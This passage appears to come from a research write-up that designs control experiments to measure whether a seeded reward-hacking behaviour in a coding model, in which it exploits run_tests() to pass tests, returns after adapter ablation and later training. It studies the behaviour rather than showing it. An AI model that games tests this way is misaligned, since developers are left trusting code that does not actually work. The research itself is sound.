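The main control would start from the same saved model and train for just as long, but with the tests locked, so that it could learn programming without being rewarded for hacking. It would then train with a fresh adapter and the loophole open. If this control took 90 steps to reach 50 per cent hacking, for example, a seeded model that took 85 probably learned little about hacking in its retained half, while one that took 15 still had much of the behaviour. Another control would split an unseeded adapter in two and reset one half. If hacking returned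 as fast in that model as in the seeded one, seeding would not have made removal more lasting.

Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison because a model can learn only from hacks it tries. The seeded model still hacked at a rate of 19.5 per cent after ablation, so a batch of 32 attempts would contain about six rewarded hacks. Qwen3-4B almost never hacked before any training. The seeded model would probably relearn quickly, largely because of its remaining hacking. To separate this effect from any hidden tendency to hack, researchers could also fine-tune every model on the same fixed set of hacks, or compare versions that start with equal hacking rates.

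The adapter and data would also affect how quickly the behaviour returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that LoRA restored forgotten knowledge faster than training all the weights, so every model in the test should get the same kind of adapter. It also found that text with a similar sentence structure to the removed material restored more of it than text on the same topic did. *BLUR* (2025) reports that even harmless, loosely related text can restore some of what a model has unlearned.

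For a coding model, legitimate programs that define their own test functions would be a good example of such harmless data, because they closely resemble the run_tests() hack. If training on them brought the hacking back, developers could accidentally undo the removal during ordinary training.
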